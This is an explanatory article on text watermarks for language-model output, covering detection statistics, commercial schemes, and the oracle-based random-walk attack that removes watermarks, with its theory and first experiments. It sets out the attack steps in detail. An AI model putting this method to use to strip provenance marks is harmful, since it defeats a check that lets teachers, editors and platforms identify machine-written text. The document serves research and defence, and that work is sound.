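# Oracle-based removal of watermarks from language-model text, and whether regenerating the watermark is a defence

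## How a text watermark is written and detected

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its choice of words. The text contains only ordinary words and readers cannot see the pattern, but anyone with the secret key can measure it and estimate how likely it is that the model wrote the text. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, have all begun to watermark text, largely because European Union law now requires providers to mark it.

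People who want to pass off machine-written text as their own have a reason to remove its watermark. One method, the oracle attack, uses an open-source model to propose small changes to the text and a second model to reject any that make it worse, until the watermark is gone. One proposed defence, regeneration, has the watermarking model rewrite a suspect text before anyone checks its origin. Both depend on how much of the text carries the watermark and how an edit affects the watermark.

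### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, from a vocabulary that typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. At each step the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns these logits into probabilities. If l_k is the logit of token k, the probability of that token is exp(l_k) divided by the sum of exp(l_i) over all tokens. The software then samples one token, or draws it at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

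Often several tokens would continue a text equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", where "grey" and "overcast" are both good continuations and the model uses a random number to choose. But after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right. Entropy measures this difference. It is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when one token takes nearly all of it. A watermark needs entropy because it works by steering choices that the model would otherwise leave to chance.

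### The green-list watermark

The most studied scheme comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Before each new token, the software feeds the secret key and the preceding token (or the last few tokens) into a hash function, which always gives the same random-looking output for the same input. That output seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fixed share γ of the tokens, for example half. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, recomputes the probabilities and samples as usual. Because the lists change with the preceding tokens, the watermark doesn't favour a fixed set of words that would reveal it.

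The boost has little effect unless the model's next token is uncertain. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50% and only "overcast" is green. Setting δ = 2 multiplies the weight of "overcast" by e², about 7.4, and raises its probability to 88%. Now suppose "Mathematica" has a probability of 99.9% and is on the red list, while every alternative is green. The same boost leaves its probability above 99%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that forbids red tokens altogether. This watermark is very easy to detect, but it damages predictable text. For example, if "Obama" is on the red list after "Barack", the model cannot write the name.

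Detection does not require the language model at all. With the key, the detector rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many tokens fall in it. Text written without the key should hit the green list about γ of the time. If G of the T tokens are green, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the green-token count in unmarked text gives the z-score, which is the surplus measured in standard deviations.

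With γ = 0.5, an unmarked passage of T = 200 tokens would contain 100 green tokens on average by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If the detector finds 140, the surplus is 40 and z = 40 / 7.07 = 5.66. A score this high should occur in fewer than one unmarked passage in a hundred million, provided each token is independently green or red with equal probability.

Whoever runs the detector must also choose a threshold above which a text counts as marked. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly use z = 4, which a 200-token passage crosses at 129 green tokens. Under the coin-toss assumption, the false positive rate (the share of unmarked texts wrongly flagged) is then about 3 in 100,000. A lower threshold would catch more marked texts but also wrongly flag more unmarked ones.

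The tests used roughly 500 passages of about 200 tokens for each setting, generated from news text prompts with OPT-1.3B, a small open model. With half the vocabulary green and δ = 2, the detector caught 98.4% of the marked passages at z = 4. With δ = 1 it caught 77%, and with δ = 5 it caught 99.6%, although a larger boost distorts the text more. The detector flagged none of the human passages, but 500 passages are far too few to confirm a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000.

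### How far to trust the false positive rate

The assumption that each token is an independent coin toss can fail in ordinary writing. If the key happens to make "Obama" green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from that one chance assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated sequence only once, which removes this source of error.

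The usual guarantee on false positives is an average over all the keys a provider might have drawn, but a real provider draws one key and applies it to everything. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, give an example: if 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average rate is 1%, but a provider with one of the latter keys wrongly flags ten times as many texts as advertised. When they tried 1,000 keys on several watermarks, many keys exceeded the target rate. They also examined detectors that set their threshold from a sample of unmarked text, as the detector in Google's SynthID-Text probably does. Such a threshold is reliable only when the texts being tested resemble the sample. On Python code, every key they tried for the SynthID-Text detector missed its 1% target.

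Some caution is needed because the companies have not published every detail of their detectors, and Dao and colleagues had to rebuild OpenAI's from a technical report. But whatever the details of a detector, its false positive rate averaged over keys can differ from the rate for the key actually in use. Dao and colleagues propose requiring stronger evidence before flagging a text. A provider who wants at least 99.5% of keys to have a false positive rate below 0.5% should flag only texts whose score would arise by chance, averaged over keys, at most 2.5 times in 100,000. For a green-list detector, this means a z-score of at least about 4.06, close to the threshold Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already chosen. This remedy does not work for detectors that learn their threshold from a sample.

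### Why short or predictable text carries little signal

For a given share of green tokens, the z-score grows with the square root of the passage's length, so doubling the score takes four times as much text. If 70% of the tokens are green and γ is 0.5, the z-score equals 0.4 × √T. A passage of 200 tokens then scores 5.66, one of 100 tokens scores 4, and one of 50 tokens scores 2.83, which is well short of the threshold even though the watermark is equally strong in all three.

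Predictability matters just as much. Kirchenbauer and colleagues prove a lower bound on the expected number of green tokens, using a quantity they call spike entropy. For a single step it is

S = Σ p_k / (1 + c·p_k)

where p_k is the probability of token k and the constant c depends only on γ and δ. S is lowest when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. The expected number of green tokens is at least T × S × γe^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ), with S averaged over the text. For γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, this guarantees a green share of 50% in fully predictable text, which is exactly what chance gives, and 88% in text where every token is equally likely. Their test passages had an average S of 0.807, for which the bound promises 142 green tokens out of 200. The real average was 159.5.

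Detection scores varied widely between passages. A continuation of an article about the Bee Gees scored 12.73. A hockey report full of dates and results scored only 2.40, because its template left the model few choices of words. In another sports story, the model reproduced almost word for word a quotation it had apparently memorised, and the passage scored −1.13, which is indistinguishable from human text.

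This also limits how far the 2023 figures apply to current models. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, point out that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further. A detection rate measured on OPT-1.3B therefore probably overstates how detectable the same watermark would be on a stronger model.

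### SynthID-Text and what the companies use now

The green-list scheme changes the token probabilities and then samples normally. Other schemes use the key to determine which token is sampled, and aim to keep each token's probability unchanged on average over the random seeds. Anthropic traces this approach to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, chooses each token through a tournament. The software hashes the key together with the last four tokens to get a seed, from which it derives m scoring functions. Each function gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. The software then draws 2^m candidates from the model's own probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the token with the higher score under the first function advances, with ties settled at random.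 The winners are paired again and compared under the second function, and so on until one token remains, which becomes the next token of the text. With m = 3 there are eight candidates and three rounds; the experiments generally used 30 rounds. To check a text, the detector recomputes the scores of its tokens and takes their mean, which should be about one half if the text is unmarked. The tournament raises the mean because a match between two different tokens produces a winner with a score of 1 three times out of four, failing only when both tokens score 0. When all the candidates are the same token, such as "Mathematica", the tournament has no choice to make and does not raise the mean.

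When each match has two competitors, the tournament preserves the model's probabilities for each token on average over seeds. Dathathri and colleagues also compared user feedback on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no loss of quality. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that the published scheme carries no message, so its detector returns a score that doesn't identify who requested the text.

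Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude. OpenAI uses Google's SynthID for images and audio (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026), but it marks text with a different watermark, textGrain. When OpenAI announced textGrain in October 2026, developers could turn it on for text from its API, and ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex were to start marking text for users in the European Union within weeks (Rijo, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, 2026).

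*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes textGrain, which groups the vocabulary into blocks and draws a slot number at each step, with every slot equally likely. Each combination of block and slot has a random score, and the software favours combinations with high scores. A cap limits this preference to a set fraction of the entropy available at that step, which keeps some of the sampling random but weakens the signal. If the key determines too many choices, answers to the same prompt start to resemble one another, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge some loss of variety between responses in SynthID-Text.

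Rijo reports OpenAI's figures, in which the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues caught 98.4% at the same length with a far stricter threshold. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different schemes, models and texts, but it fits the expectation that a watermark on a modern commercial model has less freedom to influence word choice. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) nonetheless relays OpenAI's statement that textGrain "matched or exceeded" alternatives such as SynthID.

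### Marks in tokens and marks in meaning

The green list and SynthID-Text are both token-level watermarks. The evidence lies in individual tokens, and the detector uses the neighbouring tokens to interpret it, so both watermarks are sensitive to rewording. When SynthID-Text takes its seed from the last four tokens, replacing one token removes that token's evidence and also changes the seeds for the next four. With a shorter window, each replacement changes fewer seeds, but the same contexts recur more often, and an outsider who collects enough marked text can learn which tokens the key favours.

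Sentence-level watermarks put the pattern in the meaning of whole sentences. They rely on a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers (an embedding), with similar numbers for similar meanings. In SemStamp, an early scheme of this kind, the key divides the space of possible embeddings into regions and marks some of them as valid. The language model redrafts each sentence until its embedding falls in a valid region. The detector counts sentences in valid regions much as a green-list detector counts tokens. Swapping "car" for "automobile" barely changes the embedding, so the mark should survive. However, the model may have to write each sentence several times. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) also makes clear that both placing and checking the mark depend on the encoder.

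*Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) classifies watermarks by what determines the pattern at each point in the text and how often the pattern changes. The classification includes the paper's own proposal, KeyedLex, in which the grammar of the previous sentence determines the pattern.

| Watermark | What selects the pattern, besides the key | When it changes |
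|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing; one fixed green list | Never |
| Green list of Kirchenbauer and colleagues | The preceding token or tokens | Every token |
| SynthID-Text | The preceding tokens | Every token |
| SemStamp | The meaning of the sentence | Every sentence |
| KeyedLex | The grammar of the previous sentence | Every sentence |

Their experiments suggest that watermarks that resist rewording are easier to forge, meaning to plant in text the model never wrote. On OPT-1.3B, a paraphrase erased about two thirds of SynthID's signal, but attempts to forge the mark succeeded only 6% of the time. The existing watermarks that survived paraphrase better could be forged in most attempts. A forged mark can serve as false evidence against a person or a company, so a provider cannot choose a design based only on how hard it is to erase.

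### The provider, the attacker and the verifier

The provider runs the language model, holds the key, sets the threshold and decides who may use the detector. It does not have to keep the design secret. Following a standard principle of cryptography, Carmona and colleagues assume that an attacker knows everything about the scheme except the key.

An attacker starts with a marked text and wants one of similar quality that the detector won't flag. Kirchenbauer and colleagues assume that the attacker also has public language models, but that these are much weaker than the provider's. This is reasonable, because someone with an equally good unmarked model could simply use it to write the text. Without the key, the attacker also doesn't know which tokens are green. Consider a text of 1,000 tokens, all green, with γ = 0.5. An attacker who knew the lists could change 200 tokens so that each change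 also turned the following token red, which would lower the z-score from about 32 to 6.3. Changing 200 tokens without knowing the lists produces only about 200 red tokens on average, and the score stays near 19. The attacker therefore has to rewrite much of the text without spoiling it. Researchers call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can do this, and weak if it survives only ordinary handling and low-effort edits.

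The verifier might be a teacher, an editor or an online platform, and usually knows nothing of the suspect text's history. Checking the text requires the key or access to a detector that the provider runs, and so far few people have either. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, notes that most people cannot test for Claude's mark; in August 2026, Anthropic had promised a detection service but had not given a date. Under OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), researchers get access first.

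Providers have a security reason for this reticence. Anyone with unlimited use of a detector can submit slightly different versions of a text and see how the result changes. Reconstructing every green list by brute force would take about 2.5 billion submitted tokens for a vocabulary of 50,000 and lists that depend on one preceding token. Brute force quickly becomes infeasible when the lists depend on more tokens, but an attacker who wants to remove the watermark from a single text does not need every list. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend that providers monitor detector queries for minor variants of the same passage.

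A verifier can conclude least from a low score. A person may have written the text, or another company's model may have, since each provider's key detects only that provider's watermark. The passage may be too short or too predictable to hold a signal. Or someone may have removed the watermark from text that the provider's model wrote.

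## The case that every text watermark can be removed

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that a simple procedure can remove any watermark without spoiling the text if two assumptions hold. The attacker must be able to recognise a good answer to a prompt, and must have a way of making small changes that leave the answer as good as before at least some of the time. The proof covers schemes that nobody has invented yet, because it assumes nothing about the watermark except that the detector rarely flags unmarked text.

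### The attack as a loop

The attacker starts with a prompt, such as an essay question, and the marked answer that the provider's model wrote. The attack uses two tools, which computer scientists call oracles because the attacker needs only their outputs and not their inner workings. The perturbation oracle takes a text and returns a slightly different one, for example with a few neighbouring words blanked out and filled in again. The quality oracle scores how well a text answers the prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker repeats three steps:

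1. Have the perturbation oracle propose a changed version of the current text.
2. Have the quality oracle score the proposal.
3. If the score is at least as high as that of the original marked answer, continue from the proposal. If not, discard it and continue from the current text.

After a fixed number of rounds the attacker stops and keeps the current text.

Step 3 always compares the new text with the original answer, so a change may lower the current score as long as the score doesn't fall below the original's. If the attacker accepted only improvements, the text would soon reach a version that no single change could improve, and stay there. Allowing lower scores keeps the text drifting, and this drift removes the watermark. Mathematicians call this process a random walk because chance decides each next position, given the current one.

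The attacker doesn't have the key and never consults the detector. The attacker also doesn't need to know which scheme the provider uses, because the same loop runs unchanged against a green list, SynthID-Text or any other scheme. Zhang and colleagues assume only that the attacker knows roughly how many rounds are enough.

The attacker's models can be much weaker than the provider's, because neither oracle has to be able to write a good answer. A small open-source model may fill in a few missing words convincingly even if it would write a poor essay, and the quality oracle only has to score answers.

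### Strong and weak watermarks

Zhang and colleagues define success as follows. Let x be the prompt, y the marked answer, y′ the attacker's version and Q the quality score. The attacker breaks the watermark with probability ε if, for every model and every prompt,

Pr[the detector does not flag y′, and Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y)] ≥ ε

The probability is taken over the provider's random choice of key and the random choices of the model and the attacker. Because the detector flags even unrelated text at the false positive rate, the probability can never exceed 1 minus that rate.

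Both halves of the definition are necessary. Without the condition on quality, an attacker could "remove" the watermark by submitting a different text. Low error rates alone don't make a watermark secure. A provider could append a sentence saying that an AI wrote the text, and a detector that looked for this sentence would make almost no mistakes until someone deleted it.

The theorem rules out only strong watermarks, which no attacker with limited computing power can break in this sense. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks exist and are useful. A weak watermark's detector must at least recognise copied and pasted text, and many weak schemes also tolerate edits to some fraction of the words.

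### The theorem and its assumptions

One of the theorem's three conditions is that the watermark has a low false positive rate. For any fixed text, the probability that a randomly drawn key causes the detector to flag it must be at most ε_pos. This is the average over keys that Dao and colleagues warned about, so the attacker's chance of success is also an average over keys. If a provider happens to draw a key with many false positives, the attack will fail more often than the theorem implies.

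Another condition concerns the perturbation oracle, P. For every prompt x and every text y it must satisfy

Pr[Q(x, P(x, y)) ≥ Q(x, y)] ≥ ε_pert

Each proposal must have a chance of at least ε_pert of being as good as the text it came from. This minimum can be small, so an oracle that makes the text worse nine times out of ten can still meet the condition.

The remaining condition is the most demanding. It concerns a graph in which each point is a possible answer to the prompt, and an arrow runs from text A to text B whenever the oracle could turn A into B in one step. The part of the graph containing only answers at or above the quality floor must be irreducible, meaning that a walk can get from any of these answers to any other without passing through one below the floor. It must also be aperiodic, so that the walk does not settle into a fixed pattern, such as alternating for ever between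 two halves of the graph.

On such a graph, the probability of finding the walker at a given answer approaches a fixed value as the walk gets longer, wherever it started. These values form the stationary distribution. The walk has mixed once its probabilities are within some small distance ε_dist of that distribution, and the number of steps this takes is the mixing time.

Under these conditions, the attacker succeeds with probability of about (1 − ε_pos)/2 and needs at most on the order of t/ε_pert proposals, where t is the longest mixing time for any model and prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the detector has a false positive rate of 10% and the attacker defeats it about 45% of the time. With a false positive rate of 1%, the attacker would succeed about 49.5% of the time. If the walk mixed in 500 steps and one proposal in ten preserved quality, the attacker would need roughly 5,000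 proposals.

The factor of one half arises because the theorem assumes a connected graph only for quality floors at or above the median quality of marked answers. The guarantee therefore covers only attacks that start from an answer of at least median quality, which is about half of them. If the graph is also connected at lower floors, the guarantee covers more starting points and the probability of success approaches 1 − ε_pos, the highest any attacker can reach.

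### Why the final text is independent of the key

Suppose for now that every proposal preserves quality, so that every proposal is a step of the walk. After enough steps, the probability of ending at any particular answer is almost exactly that answer's stationary probability. The stationary probability depends on the prompt, the quality floor and the perturbation oracle, but not on the key, because the attacker built the oracle without knowing the key and the provider drew the key independently of the oracle.

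The final text is therefore as independent of the key as an essay written before the provider drew the key. By the condition on false positives, the detector flags such a text with probability at most ε_pos. Allowing for the small remaining distance from the stationary distribution, the text escapes detection with probability at least (1 − ε_pos)(1 − ε_dist). Since ε_dist shrinks exponentially as the walk continues, the attacker can bring this bound as close to 1 − ε_pos as desired. *Watermarking in the Sand* (Edelman, Zhang and Barak, 2023), a plain-language account of the result by three of the researchers, states the same limit in terms of detection, whose probability eventually falls to the false positive rate.

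Real perturbation oracles often make the text worse, so the attacker needs the quality oracle to check each proposal. The attacker discards any proposal below the quality floor and requests another. On average this takes at most 1/ε_pert attempts per step, so bad proposals slow the attack but don't affect the rest of the argument.

The floor might still depend on the key, because it is the quality of the marked answer, which the key helped to determine. Zhang and colleagues therefore define the median in their third condition over all the keys that the provider might have drawn.

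According to the proof, any detector accurate enough to be useful leaves almost all good answers unmarked, and the attacker needs to reach only one of them. If the false positive rate is 1%, then on average over keys at most 1% of the good answers, weighted by their stationary probabilities, count as marked. The provider could enlarge the marked share so that the attacker's altered text would land in it more often, but the detector would then also flag more of the answers that people write themselves.

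How long this takes depends on the mixing time. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, restate a standard upper bound, which is proportional to

1/(1 − g) × log(1 / (π_min × ε_dist))

Here π_min is the smallest stationary probability of any answer, and g is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of step probabilities between answers. The value of g lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when the graph has bottlenecks, meaning large groups of answers with few paths between them.

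The number of possible answers affects the bound only through its logarithm. Even if every sequence of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 were a good answer, and all were equally likely, the logarithm would be only about 2,200. The main uncertainty is about bottlenecks in the graph. Nobody can compute g for a graph of this size, so an attacker cannot use the theorem to decide when to stop. Harel-Canada and colleagues also dispute that real walks mix quickly enough to matter.

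### Why resistance to simple edits does not carry over

Many watermarks do survive a good deal of editing, and a short calculation shows how much. Take again the passage of 200 tokens with 140 green ones, γ = 0.5 and a z-score of 5.66. Suppose that only the preceding token selects the green list, as in the basic scheme that Räz (2024) explains in *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks*. An attacker without the key replaces a randomly chosen fraction f of the tokens. A token still provides evidence only if the attacker has changed neither it nor the token before it, which has a probability of (1 − f)². Every other token is now green half the time, as in unmarked text. The expected score is therefore

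z = 5.66 × (1 − f)²

The z-score falls below the usual threshold of 4 once the attacker has replaced about 16% of the tokens, or 32 of the 200. It falls below 1.645 at about 46%, or 92 tokens. Unmarked text exceeds 1.645 about one time in twenty.

The same reasoning gives the figures for other designs and lengths, always assuming that 70% of the tokens are green at the start:

| What selects the green list, besides the key | 200 tokens, score below 4 | 200 tokens, score below 1.645 | 1,000 tokens, score below 4 | 1,000 tokens, score below 1.645 |
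|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one fixed list) | 29% | 71% | 68% | 87% |
| One preceding token | 16% | 46% | 44% | 64% |
| Four preceding tokens | 7% | 22% | 21% | 34% |

Replacing one token in six at random would make most passages hard to read, and replacing nearly half would turn them into nonsense. So when an attacker edits blindly, most edits severe enough to remove the watermark also ruin the text. Longer texts are even safer, except where a long context makes each edit more damaging to the watermark.

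The loop gets round this protection because the quality oracle checks each change before the attacker makes the next one, so damage does not build up as the changes accumulate. Suppose that each accepted change replaces one randomly chosen token out of the 200, again without knowledge of the key. After t accepted changes the expected score is about 5.66 × e^(−t/100), which drops below 4 after 35 changes and below 1.645 after 124. Some of these 124 changes hit a token that the attacker had already replaced, so they alter about 92 different tokens, as many as the blind editor did, but each version along the way was an acceptable answer.

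After 124 changes, more than half of the original tokens are still in place and the passage may well make the same points in the same order, so the walk is far from mixed. The theorem requires mixing because it covers every possible watermark, including one that the provider hides in the argument or structure of the text. To remove a watermark in individual tokens, an attacker only needs to disturb most of the tokens or their neighbours. Slow mixing therefore doesn't show that a token-level watermark would survive the walk.

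Some schemes are provably robust, but only up to a stated number of edits. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) calls a watermark robust if the detector still recognises every text whose edit distance from the marked original is within a fixed fraction of the text's length. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) proves this kind of robustness against attackers who adapt their edits to what they observe. The tolerated fraction of edits is proportional to α⁷, up to logarithmic factors, where α is a constant tied to the entropy of the text. If α is 0.1, then α⁷ is one in ten million, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

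*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) describes a watermark that survives substitutions in a constant fraction of the text. The scheme divides the text into blocks and hides in each block a digital signature of the previous block. To prevent forgery, it requires the detector to reject any text that is far from everything the model has written. This rule helps a provider who fears false attribution, but it also means that once an attacker has changed a text enough, the detector will almost certainly treat it as unmarked.

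None of these guarantees contradicts the theorem. They apply to texts that stay close to the marked original, but the loop checks each proposal against the prompt and sets no limit on how much the text can differ from the original.

### How plausible the assumptions are

Zhang and colleagues base their case for the quality oracle on the heuristic that "verification is easier than generation". For example, a reader can often recognise a good essay without being able to write one. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof of this. They mainly argue that the watermarked model can serve as its own judge, since a model that can write answers of a given standard should also be able to recognise that standard. Edelman and colleagues add that the provider cannot prevent this by watermarking the verdicts, because a yes, a no or a single number has too little entropy to hold a watermark.

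The heuristic is most convincing where a correct answer is easy to check, as with a solved equation. Essays can't be checked this way, and Harel-Canada and colleagues, who compared automated judges with human readers, concluded that the heuristic did not hold for the models they tested. A provider could also watch for users who submit thousands of nearly identical texts for grading, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues advised for detector queries. The attacker would then have to use a weaker judge running on their own hardware.

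The theorem assumes a perfect judge. A real one can reject harmless changes, which closes off paths and slows the walk, or approve harmful ones, which makes the text worse. If half of 1,000 proposals are harmful, a judge that wrongly approves 1% of those lets five through. Occasional random errors partly correct themselves, because later proposals still have to match the original answer's score. A systematic error, such as failing to notice false statements, is more serious because nothing in the loop would repair the damage. Zhang and colleagues note that one could relax the definition to allow a small loss of quality, and expect that this may be necessary in practice.

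The assumption of a connected graph can fail for some prompts. If a prompt asks for the solution to a set of linear equations in a fixed format, there is only one good answer, so the walk has no other good answer to move to. Zhang and colleagues reply that the model could not have watermarked this answer either. A watermark needs many good answers so that the key can select a few of them, and having many also gives the attacker other answers to move to.

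This reply shows that there must be many good answers, but not that small steps connect them. One good essay may argue for a longer school day and another against it, while a text halfway between them contradicts itself and fails the quality check. The graph would then split into disconnected parts. The theorem also requires the graph to be connected at every quality floor from the median up to a perfect score, and raising the floor removes answers that might have connected others.

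Islands would not protect a token-level watermark, because each island contains many wordings of the same essay and only a small share of them are marked. They would protect a watermark whose key determined which island the model wrote on. The perturbation oracle may rewrite a whole section, so the attacker could use larger changes to cross gaps between islands that small changes cannot. But larger changes fail the quality check more often, so the attack takes longer.

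### Why better models would favour the attacker

Zhang and colleagues expect the balance to shift towards the attacker over time. More capable models make better quality oracles and better perturbation oracles, for images and sound as well as text. Watermarking gets no comparable benefit and may even become less effective, since Dathathri and colleagues observed that more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token.

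As an extreme thought experiment, suppose that a prompt has N good answers. The attacker takes a hash function that turns any text into a number between 1 and 2^256, and adds the condition that the answer's hash must be less than 2^256/N. Each good answer meets this condition with probability 1/N, so on average one does. A model that followed the prompt would have no choice of answer, and therefore no way to insert a watermark.

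Zhang and colleagues stress that their attack does not work this way, and they note that the models of November 2023 could not evaluate even simple hash functions. Even a model that could compute hashes would also have to find the one suitable answer. If it did this by writing drafts and testing them, removing ten bits of freedom would take about a thousand drafts and removing twenty would take about a million, and a long essay has far more freedom than that. The thought experiment is better read as an extreme case of the general point that a model able to satisfy more detailed instructions can leave less to chance.

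The prediction also depends on how the marked model compares with public models. The quality oracle has to distinguish good answers from bad ones up to the standard of the marked model's own answers, so improving only the marked model makes the attack harder, unless that model is also the judge. If unmarked public models were just as good, nobody would need to remove a watermark. The attack matters most when public models are weaker than the marked model but can still edit and judge text that they could not have written.

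### Other impossibility proofs

Shehata, Kolluri and Saxena (2024), in *CLUE-MARK*, give a short proof of a related result for images, and their reasoning applies to any medium. Suppose a detector always finds a watermark and almost never flags unmarked content, nobody without the key can notice the watermark, and it survives every change that preserves quality. An attacker could then draw a fresh key and use it to generate a new answer to the same prompt. No efficient test can tell answers made with the two keys apart, so by the paper's definition the new answer has the same quality as the old one. If the original detector flags the new answer, the watermark produces false positives, and if it doesn't, the watermark has failed to survive, so either result contradicts the assumptions. The proof needs no random walk and no assumption about mixing, but the attacker must be able to run the watermarking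 scheme on a model as good as the provider's. Zhang and colleagues' attacker has no such model, which makes their result much more relevant to practice.

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the earlier *Watermarks in the Sand*, proves a limit that requires no oracles. It treats a watermark as a hidden string of symbols from an alphabet of size q. If an attacker who alters each symbol independently can change more than a fraction 1 − 1/q of them, no reliable detector can recognise the string. For a binary string the limit is one half. The limit is 1 − 1/q because, if an attacker replaces every symbol with a random one, each matches the original by chance one time in q, so a fraction 1 − 1/q changes and nothing of the original signal is left.

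Francati and colleagues also construct codes that survive any lower rate of corruption, so the limit is exact. However, it applies to hidden symbols, not words. They observe that removing a watermark from text usually takes extensive edits that alter the content, whereas cropping and resizing an image was enough to defeat one advanced image watermark. Their theorem gives the point at which a signal of this type must be lost, but does not establish whether a text can reach that point and remain a good answer. Zhang and colleagues' theorem addresses this question, but relies on assumptions about the oracles.

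*Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks* (Sato, Takezawa and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier proof. It assumes that the watermark changes the meaning of a text only slightly and that the detector never flags unmarked text. Under these assumptions, some function can erase the watermark without the key. If the watermark lowers quality by at most ε and moves the text by an average distance of at most ε′, the erased text is at most ε + ε′ worse than unmarked text. Zhang and colleagues object that the proof allows the attacker unlimited computing time and access to the unmarked model's outputs. The proof therefore shows that an eraser exists, but not that running it is feasible.

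### Quality and meaning

The oracle attack preserves the quality of an answer but not its meaning. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a student with a watermarked essay needs only an essay without the watermark that would get the same grade. Over a long random walk, the examples, the order of the points and even the conclusion may change, as long as each version passes the quality oracle's check. This gives the attacker much more freedom than paraphrasing would.

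For many purposes, it hardly matters whether removing the watermark preserves the text's meaning as well as its quality. A student may not care which good essay they hand in. Someone who wants a news story making a particular claim will have put the claim in the prompt, so the quality oracle would reject a version without it as a bad answer. Meaning needs separate protection when the watermarked text contains something valuable that was not in the prompt, such as an original plot or a piece of analysis.

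Some researchers therefore set a stricter test. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* counts an attack as successful only if it evades the detector and preserves the content of the marked text. An attacker can adapt the loop to this test by having the quality oracle reject any version that changes the original meaning. The graph then contains only paraphrases of the marked text, and the stationary distribution depends on that text's meaning.

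Whether the proof still works depends on how the watermark uses the key. If the key influenced only the choice between equivalent words, the meaning contains no information about the key. The final text is then still independent of the key, although the attacker has fewer versions to move between. But if the key influenced what the text says, any rewording that preserves the meaning also preserves some information about the key. SemStamp, which steers each sentence into a permitted region of meaning, is a partial example. Rewording can still move a sentence out of its region, so the protection depends on how strictly the attacker has to preserve the meaning and how large the regions are.

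Sato and colleagues construct a miniature watermark of this kind with two prompts and three texts, A, B and C. A and C are good answers to the first prompt, while B and C are good answers to the second. The unmarked model answers the first prompt with A and the second with B, and the watermarked model answers both with C. An eraser given only C, and not the prompt, cannot safely replace it, because A is useless for the second prompt and B for the first. The watermark is therefore impossible to erase, and it does not make the answers worse.

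This works only because the eraser does not know the prompt. Zhang and colleagues' attacker knows the prompt and has a quality oracle, so a single accepted proposal from C to whichever other text fits the prompt would remove the watermark. Hiding a watermark in meaning protects against attackers who must preserve the meaning or who don't know the prompt, but not against a student who knows the prompt and needs only a good answer to it.

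It also requires a task that lets the model choose what to say. Sato and colleagues point out that the correct translations or summaries of a given text are all similar, which leaves little room to vary the meaning according to a key. They see more promise in essays, where good answers can differ widely. However, essays also give an attacker who cares only about the grade the most freedom to change what the text says.

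## Whether the oracle attack works in practice

The theorem assumes a judge that never errs and a walk that runs long enough to mix. A real attacker has neither, so only experiments can show how often the attack succeeds and how it affects the text. The two most detailed studies reached opposite conclusions. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues used the attack to remove three text watermarks with little apparent loss of quality. In July 2025, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Harel-Canada and colleagues reported removing the watermark from only 26% of texts, or 10% after excluding those that human readers found worse than the original.

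### The first experiments

In the 2023 tests, Zhang and colleagues generated the marked text with Llama-2-7B, a small open model released that year. They gave it the first 20 tokens of a news article and had it continue for about 200 tokens. They used three watermarks: the green list of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the Unigram scheme with its single fixed list, and EXP, which, like SynthID-Text, uses the key to decide which token to sample.

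The perturbation oracle was T5-XL, a model trained to fill gaps in text. In each round the software blanked out a run of six words and T5 filled the gap. A reward model, trained on human preferences to score answers, then compared the result with the original watermarked passage. If the result passed, GPT-3.5 checked it for faults that the reward model tended to miss, such as repetition, bad grammar and irrelevant phrases. When too many replacements in a row failed, the software undid the last accepted change and tried a different one.

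GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, then compared each attacked passage with its original in both orders, because it tended to favour whichever text came first. A strong preference for the attacked passage counted as +1, a strong preference for the original as −1, and anything else as 0.

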